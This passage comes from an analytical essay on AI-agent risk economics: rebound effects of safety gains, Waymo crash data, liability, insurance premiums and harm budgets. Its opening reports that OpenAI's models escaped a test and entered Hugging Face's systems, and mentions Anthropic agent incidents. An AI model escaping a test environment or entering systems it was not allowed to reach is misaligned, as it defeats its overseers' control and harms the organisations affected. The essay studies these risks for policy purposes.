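Anthropic's incidents show how much the second factor can change. The earliest occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Without the search, the count would have been zero. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a jump that summer, caused by OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's decision to check.

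Surveys of the public avoid part of this problem because everyone is asked the same question. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, and found no detectable increase since the release of the powerful model Claude Fable 5. This makes a sudden large wave of successful attacks on individuals less likely, but doesn't rule out a moderate rise. For example, if each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in the first, a rise to 12% in the second would be within sampling error. Attacks on companies might not show up in these polls at all.

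### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are probably the best-measured AI systems that act in the world. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver and how many crashes they have had. Federal rules require it to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, including those that weren't its fault. Here, miles stand in for actions and injury crashes for harmful failures.

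Waymo reports its results as reductions compared with human drivers, from which we can calculate the number of crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had 1,024 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had 183. The same calculation works for Waymo's report through December 2025 and for the figures through March 2026 in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026).

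| Data through | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes | Crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 122 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 0.70 | 155 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 183 | 3 |

These totals are all cumulative from the start of the service, so they cannot fall. Waymo warns that counts alone can make safety seem to be getting worse when the rate is falling. That is a fair warning for judging how safe the cars are, but H is a count, so we need the crashes in each period to see whether it is rising.

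The total for June 2026 includes Atlanta, which the December report left out. In the other four cities, the cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 and had about 54 injury crashes, or 0.59 per million miles. In the previous half-year they drove about 75 million miles, going by the total of 96 million through June 2025 in Tangermann, in *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical*. If the crash rate in those months matched the average up to December, there were about 53 injury crashes. Driving therefore grew by 23% while the number of injury crashes stayed about the same. (Some of this driving replaced more dangerous human driving, which H for Waymo alone doesn't count.)

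The drop in the crash rate could still be due to chance. The rate in early 2026 was 18% below the average up to December, but the 95% interval runs from a 40% fall to a 13% rise. A change in the mix of cities doesn't explain the drop, because the cumulative rate fell in all four cities and Los Angeles, which has the highest rate, accounted for a growing share of the miles.

Even 271 million miles is too few to estimate the rate of the worst crashes precisely. There have been three, the same number as in Anthropic's first review, so the upper end of the 95% interval is again 14 times the lower end. To have a good chance of detecting that the rate had halved, Waymo would need about 49 such crashes before the improvement. That would take 4.4 billion miles, or 21 years at 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Alvarez gives.

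An independent study broadly supports the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. Across four markets, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although they had more in Austin. Waymo's own comparison uses injury crashes and covers a longer period, so the two percentages needn't match.

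Waymo (2025) notes that an amendment to the federal crash reporting order took effect in mid-June 2025, so crash counts from before and after that date may not cover the same kinds of crashes. Even so, the data on self-driving cars are far better than the data on agents that work on computers. For those agents, there is no common unit like the mile and no general duty to report each harmful failure in enough detail for outsiders to check the count.

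### Why ε is still unknown

We can't calculate ε even from Waymo's data, because we can't observe how much the company would have grown with a higher crash rate. It drove more miles partly because it expanded in its existing cities and entered new ones. Riders and regulators presumably care about safety, but also about price, waiting times and many other things.

New language models differ from their predecessors in price and ability as well as reliability, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in use is due to reliability. Suppose a new model fails half as often as its predecessor, costs half as much and gets four times as much use. If reliability caused all of the growth, ε is 2 and further safety gains would backfire. If the lower price caused all of it, ε is 0. Every split in between fits the data equally well, and a second release with the same proportional changes wouldn't narrow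 the range.

Actual releases look much like this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Capabilities are also rising, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in November 2026, up from the previous record of 169. Anthropic found that its production models had generally become less prone to the biased reasoning behind the July incidents. Growth has other causes too. According to Stein, for example, the share of new tool packages written with AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% in about a year, so agents now gain new uses with less human effort.

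Even if a researcher could hold price and capability fixed, sparse data on failures would bias the estimate of ε downward. Suppose models typically differ in reliability by a factor of two, and the researcher estimates each model's failure rate from about three failures. Much of the apparent variation in reliability would then be noise, which users don't respond to, so a true ε of 1 would be estimated as roughly 0.6. The two-way causation that inflated the energy estimates biases them in the opposite direction, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

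News about safety offers one way around the problem. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July 2026, the price and abilities of its models didn't change, but people's view of their safety may have. A researcher could compare how use of Claude changed after that date with how use of other companies' models changed. The comparison would be imperfect because OpenAI had made its own disclosure nine days earlier and some readers may have become more wary of all agents. It would also measure the response to bad news, and people may respond less to news that an agent has become safer.

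### How a developer could measure it

A staggered release would be cleaner. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that halves the rate of harmful failures without affecting its agent's price, speed or abilities. It could give the safeguard to a random half of its business customers now and to the rest six months later. During those six months, the difference in growth between the two groups would be the effect of the safeguard.

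Say that customers with the safeguard increase their agents' actions by 60% over the six months, while the others increase theirs by 40%. Then

ε = ln(1.6 / 1.4) / ln 2 ≈ 0.19

The first group's growth alone would have given 0.68.

The developer could estimate τ in the same way. Suppose both groups start by reviewing half of their agents' actions, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the failures among the actions they review, so 55% of all failures take effect. Customers with the safeguard then reduce their reviews to 45% of actions, and the others change nothing. In the group with the safeguard, 59.5% of failures now take effect, so τ is ln(59.5/55) / ln 2, or about 0.11. The sum ε + τ is then about 0.3, and the safeguard reduces harm by 38% instead of 50%. The developer would also need to record whether customers gave the agent wider permissions or more valuable work, because either would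 increase τ.

The safeguard should be assigned at random by company rather than by employee, because a company usually sets one review policy for everyone. The developer would also have to decide whether to announce the safeguard. Customers who hear about it may respond at once, while others would respond only as they noticed fewer problems. The developer could measure both effects, without misleading anyone about their protection, by telling a random half of the customers who receive the safeguard.

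The number of companies the developer needs depends mostly on the size of the safety gain. Companies' use of agents grows at very different rates, which can make a modest response hard to detect. If the logarithm of growth has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the safeguard doubles reliability, the developer needs about 256 companies in each group to estimate ε to within 0.2. If the safeguard makes the agent ten times as reliable, 24 in each group are enough. Measuring the failure rate should be easier, at least for common failures, because the developer can pool all the companies' actions.

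Withholding a safeguard from some customers for six months has a real downside. This is easier to justify if the developer would have released the safeguard in stages anyway, to check that it works, but it would be hard to justify if the safeguard is meant to prevent catastrophic failures.

The result could still miss part of the response, because six months may be too short for companies to rewrite their rules on review. Swedish drivers took up to two years to return to their old habits. The experiment would also leave out companies that start using agents only because agents have become safer, so it would tend to underestimate ε. But customers with the safeguard might win business from those without it, and the work that moved between the groups would make ε look too high.

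Finally, the experiment does not measure how the safeguard changes the developer's own behaviour. If the safeguard lets the developer release a more dangerous model sooner, both groups of customers receive that model, so the extra risk does not show up in a comparison between them.

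## Liability, rate standards and limits on total harm

Lawmakers will have to act before anyone has measured ε. Their choices will also change ε, because the law determines how much companies pay for the harm their agents cause.

### Care and activity

People can reduce accidents by being more careful each time they do something risky, or by doing it less often. Economists call the first the level of care and the second the level of activity. For agents, care lowers the failure rate or the severity, and activity is the volume of actions. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that two common legal rules, negligence and strict liability, treat care and activity differently. Under negligence, people pay for the harm they cause only if they were careless, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

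In one example, taxi drivers under a negligence rule drive carefully, so they never have to pay for the pedestrians they still sometimes hit. Competition keeps fares at the cost of running a taxi, with nothing added for accidents. People therefore take too many rides, which causes more accidents. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm to pedestrians, so people take fewer rides.

The earlier example of an agent that costs $1 per action and does $10,000 of damage per failure shows how much this can matter. As before, a review costs $2 per action and catches nine failures in ten, the price elasticity η is 2, and companies would take 1 million actions at a full cost of $11. Assume that courts call a company negligent if it skips a review that would prevent more harm than it costs. Total harm is then

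| Failure rate before review | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,210 million | $13.4 million | $7.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $121 million | $121 million | $30.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $12.1 million | $12.1 million | $10.0 million |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a review prevents $9 of expected damage, so both negligence and strict liability lead companies to review every action. Strict liability also makes them pay $1 per action for the failures that reviewers miss, so they take 7.6 million actions instead of the 13.4 million they take under negligence. At 1 in 10,000, a review prevents 90 cents of expected damage, so no court would require it and negligence law has no effect. The tenfold safety gain has then cut the full cost per action from $3 to $1, and harm has risen ninefold.

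Courts could in principle treat excessive use as negligence. A judge can decide whether a company should have reviewed a payment, but would find it much harder to decide whether the company should have sent two million emails or three million.

Many of the people harmed by agents will be customers of the deployer. Shavell finds that a negligence rule works for customers who know the risk, because they consider it when deciding what to buy. Under the same rule, restaurant-goers who underestimate the risk of food poisoning eat out too often. Strict liability corrects this by adding the expected harm to the price of the meal, but only for losses that money can compensate. Few customers could tell whether a bank's agent fails once in 10,000 actions or once in 100,000, so this argument for strict liability applies strongly to agents.

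Strict liability also has a gap: if drivers pay for every accident, careful pedestrians have no reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. For agents, that will usually be the deployer's activity, since people often can't tell that an agent is handling their data, let alone avoid it.

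Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the second condition. Requiring that an activity be uncommon would remove strict liability for AI agents just as their use became widespread.

### The share of losses that deployers bear

In practice, deployers often pay for only part of the harm they cause. In the full-cost model, b is the share they pay. Without reviewers and at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a deployer that pays for all the harm has a full cost of $11 per action, and one that pays for a tenth has a full cost of $2. With η at 2, the second deployer takes about 30 times as many actions, (11/2)², and does about 30 times as much harm, $303 million instead of $10 million.

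If the failure rate then falls to 1 in 10,000, harm triples to $30 million when deployers bear all the losses, a rebound of 325%. When they bear a tenth of the losses, harm falls by two-thirds to $100 million, a rebound of 26%. The second group still does more than three times as much harm, although comparing only the rebounds would suggest that it responds better to safety gains.

A larger b always means less harm in this model, because it raises the cost of an action and nothing else changes. It also makes failures a larger part of that cost, which raises ε. The two effects are closely linked. Since b and p enter the full cost only through the product b × p × s, a 1% rise in b lowers volume by the same percentage as a 1% rise in p would. With the failure rate and severity fixed,

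percentage change in H for a 1% rise in b = −ε

A large rebound can therefore be a sign that deployers pay for some of the risk and that making them pay for more of it would reduce harm considerably. But use can also respond strongly to reliability for other reasons, such as savings on supervision.

### When the manufacturer pays

Someone other than the deployer, such as the manufacturer, may be better placed to prevent failures. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose that operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own carelessness, and that the manufacturer pays for the rest. In their model, expected harm is proportional to how much the operator uses the robot and how much other people are exposed to it, and inversely proportional to what the manufacturer spends on research.

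The rule gives the manufacturer the right incentive to do research and everyone else the right incentive to be careful. But careful operators pay nothing for the remaining accidents, so they use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer measure use and charge a fee equal to its expected liability, such as a fee per mile for a self-driving car. A safer robot then has a lower fee, so manufacturers still compete on safety.

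AI developers already measure how much customers use their models, so such a fee would be practical, but its effect depends on whether it is charged per action. Suppose an action costs $1 to run and has an expected loss of $1. If the developer adds $1 to the price of each action, the customer pays $2 per action. If it instead recovers the losses through a flat annual fee, each additional action costs the customer $1. With η at 2, customers who accept the flat fee would use the agent four times as much as they would under the per-action fee, and cause four times the harm.

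Guerra and colleagues prefer to put this liability on manufacturers because manufacturers can pass it on through prices, whereas operators have no comparable way to make manufacturers do more research. Their model excludes fully autonomous robots, which operators cannot control. The argument for a usage fee should still apply to these robots, because someone decides how much work an agent gets even if it runs alone.

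The fee doesn't affect bystanders who have no contract with anyone involved. Guerra and colleagues also discuss a later proposal by Shavell that damages for accidents with automated vehicles should go to the state. Victims would then bear their own losses and injurers would pay an equal amount to the state, so both would have a reason to limit their activity. But victims would gain nothing by suing.

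### Better alignment and less checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models companies that choose how much to spend on checking their agents. It measures the harmful part of agents' work as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × volume

The three terms roughly correspond to the failure rate, the share of failures that nobody stops, and N. A company weighs the cost of verification against its liability for what remains unverified. It spends more on verification when its liability or volume is higher, and less when its agents are better aligned. If it has no liability, it spends as little as it can.

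Reduced verification can cancel the gain in alignment, depending on how verification works. Suppose each extra $1 million spent on verification halves the unverified share of the work. The company then keeps spending until its remaining expected liability is about $1.44 million (1/ln 2). If a new model halves the misaligned share, the company cuts verification spending by $1 million and the unverified share doubles. Harm returns to its original level even with volume fixed, so the severity elasticity τ is 1. Further gains in alignment reduce harm only once the company has no verification left to cut.

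If the company's liability for the same harm doubles instead, the company spends another $1 million on verification and harm halves. If returns to verification diminish more sharply than in this example, better alignment does lower harm, but by less than if the company kept checking as much as before.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds that each company's verification produces tools and knowledge that help others, so companies spend too little on it whenever they bear only part of the harm. It also warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two may make the same mistakes. The measured verified share would then rise while the real share did not. The paper sketches these effects without estimating their size, but the staggered release described earlier could test the prediction about checking.

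### What insurance premiums respond to

An insured deployer doesn't pay for each failure itself, so its incentives depend on how the insurer sets the premium. Trout and colleagues recommend starting the premium calculation from severity × probability × usage, which is the same product as H. If the premium changes with all three factors, the deployer pays for expected harm through the premium and behaves as if it bore the losses directly.

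Premiums seldom work this way yet. Insurers typically estimate a company's exposure from its size or revenue. Trout and colleagues call this crude, since one company may occasionally use AI to summarise documents while another of the same size runs fleets of customer-service agents. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned nor excluded this risk, so insurers had not priced it.

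In the next table, a company insures all its losses, and its agents' failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Each action again costs $1 to run, each failure does $10,000 of damage, and there are no reviewers. If the premium depends only on the number of actions, it stays at $10 per action.

| Premium follows | Cost of one more action | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and failure rate | $11, then $2 | $10 million | $30.3 million |
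| Volume only | $11 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Failure rate only, or neither | $1 | $1,210 million | $121 million |

A premium that depends only on volume produces the least harm after the safety gain, but it gives the company no reason to pay for a safer agent. It also prevents much useful work, because the company must pay $11 for each action even though an action now costs only $2, including its expected harm. A premium that depends only on the failure rate rewards the company for buying a safer agent but does not limit how much the company uses it.

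Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from AI developers, much as car insurers use devices that record how people drive. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones. Discounts for safeguards could address the failure rate. Cyber insurers already offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

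Insurers can also require precautions directly. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. Some of that gap may exist because insurers accepted companies that were already safer.

Compulsory insurance matters most for losses that a deployer couldn't pay. A company with $5 million in assets bears at most 0.5% of a $1 billion loss, however much it legally owes. If it must insure the full amount at a premium that reflects the risk, it pays the whole expected loss in advance.

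### Limits on the rate, the price and the total

Regulators can also act before any harm occurs. They can set a ceiling on the failure rate, charge companies for their agents' actions, or set a budget for total harm. A charge can be a fixed sum per action or equal to each action's expected loss. A budget of H̄ limits volume to

N ≤ H̄ / (p × s)

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a limit of this form, in which the permitted volume depends on how well aligned the agents are and how much of their work someone has verified. Doubling reliability doubles the permitted volume if severity stays fixed, but increases it by only two-thirds if severity also rises by 20%.

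To compare these rules, suppose deployers bear none of the losses. An action costs $1 to run and fails once in 10,000 times, causing $10,000 of damage. Without any rule, deployers take 121 million actions and cause $121 million of harm. The table shows what happens under each rule when the failure rate falls tenfold, and when demand for agents also triples for unrelated reasons.

| Rule | Harm at 1 in 10,000 | Harm at 1 in 100,000 | With demand tripled as well |
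|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 | $121 million | $12.1 million | $36.3 million |
| Charge of $1 per action | $30.3 million | $3.0 million | $9.1 million |
| Charge equal to expected loss | $30.3 million | $10.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Budget of $30.3 million | $30.3 million | $12.1 million | $30.3 million |

The ceiling does nothing here, because the agents already meet it. A stricter one would force an improvement, but harm would still grow in step with demand. Figures from Trout and colleagues illustrate the weakness. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of AI incidents rose 3.8-fold while their index of use rose 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, so the industry could have met a steadily tightening ceiling while the total almost quadrupled. (The incident index combines media reports, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, and much of it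 concerns chatbots, so it is poor evidence of the actual trend for agents.)

The fixed charge is the easiest rule to apply, since it requires only a count of actions. But it is the same for reading a web page as for transferring money, and companies don't pay less when their agents become safer. A charge equal to expected loss solves both problems if someone can estimate the loss. Strict liability charges companies for actual losses afterwards, so nobody needs to know the failure rate in advance.

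Only the budget limits total harm regardless of demand. In the table, the budget doesn't restrict use after the safety gain until demand triples. While the budget restricts use, a safety gain allows more actions and leaves harm unchanged, so the offset is exactly 100%, as with a developer that always releases the most capable model its risk standard allows. Harm falls again only once agents are so safe that companies no longer want to use the whole budget. In the table, after demand has tripled, this requires cutting the failure rate by more than a further sixth. A regulator that wants safety gains to reduce harm before that point would have to lower the budget as agents improve.

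A budget makes most sense for damage so severe that no payment could make up for it. But the failure rate is hardest to measure for those events, and a budget for average harm can miss shared faults that make the worst years far worse. Regulators would also have to divide the budget between companies. If each company received the same budget regardless of size, a large deployer could get around the limit by splitting into several companies.

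### What existing rules limit

California's SB 53, which applies to large AI developers, focuses on the severity of individual incidents. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A thousand incidents that each did $10 million of damage would total $10 billion without meeting this definition. Wider use can still matter indirectly, because it makes at least one very large incident more likely.

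The law also lets developers set much of the standard themselves. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they must publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify models whose capabilities could pose such a risk. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of how many people use it.

Some companies have set ceilings on failure rates. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two from xAI, which develops the Grok models. The first requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and the second requires it to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The post calls these thresholds nearly meaningless because meeting them is little evidence of safety. They also don't limit the total number of failures. With 1,000 restricted queries a day, the first would allow almost 50 answers, and with a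 million it would allow almost 50,000.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) bases its safety strategy on individual model behaviours, such as vulnerability to prompts that get around safeguards and a tendency to deceive users. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) promises measures that keep risks at "an appropriate level", which could refer to a rate or a total. A threshold for total harm would have to mention how much people use the model, and neither the definition in SB 53 nor xAI's two ceilings does so.

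### Whether more harm is a loss

An increase in total harm isn't necessarily bad, because the extra use also has benefits. Gillingham and colleagues make this argument about energy. People who drive more because their car is efficient value the extra trips, so trying to prevent this rebound for its own sake would usually make society worse off. Rebound causes a net loss only if the extra driving harms other people more than it benefits the drivers.

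We can check this condition in the example without reviewers, where the failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, an action costs $2, including $1 of expected harm. If deployers bear all the losses, they add 29 million actions, each worth between $2 and $11 to them. These added actions create about $40 million of value after subtracting all the harm they cause, even though total harm triples.

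If deployers bear only a tenth of the losses, they add 70 million actions, each worth between $1.10 and $2.00 to them. Nearly all of these are worth less than their full cost of $2. Deployers gain about $22 million from the extra use, while other people lose about $63 million. This rebound of 26% is therefore harmful, even though the rebound of 325% is beneficial. The safety gain is still worth having, because it cuts other people's losses from $272 million to $90 million despite the rebound.

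Gillingham and colleagues infer benefits from people's choices, which requires that people know what they are choosing. A deployer that underestimates its agents' failure rate may add actions that cost it more than they bring in. The calculation also doesn't work well for deaths, since paying someone's family doesn't undo the loss.

Agents can also prevent harm by replacing people who make more mistakes. Let λ be the share of agent actions that replace human ones, and let h now stand for the expected harm of one human action. Then

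net harm = N × (p × s − λ × h)

More use lowers net harm when the expected harm of an agent's action (p × s) is less than the share of agent actions that replace human ones times the expected harm of a human action (λ × h). If a human action does $2 of expected harm and an agent's does $1, more than half of the agent's actions must replace human ones. At 70%, each agent action prevents a net 40 cents of harm, and at 30% it adds 40 cents. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they reduce the total number of these crashes as long as more than 18% of their miles replace human driving.

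Displacement also changes the condition for a safety gain to backfire. If λ, h and severity stay the same, a gain always lowers net harm when p × s is at or below λ × h. Otherwise, it raises net harm only if

ε > 1 / (1 − λh / (p × s))

Without displacement, the threshold is one, as before. If displaced human work would have done half as much harm as the agents do, the threshold is two.

When agents become safer, the new work they take on may replace human work less often than their existing work does, because some of it is work nobody would have paid a person to do. Suppose agents take 100 million actions with $1 of expected harm each, and 70% replace human actions that do $2 of harm. Net harm is −$40 million. Reliability then doubles, which cuts expected harm to 50 cents per action, and companies add 50 million actions, of which only 20% replace human work. Each added action prevents an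 average of 40 cents of harm, so together they raise net harm by $5 million. But net harm from the original actions falls to −$90 million, which brings the total to −$85 million, more than double the net reduction in harm before agents became safer.
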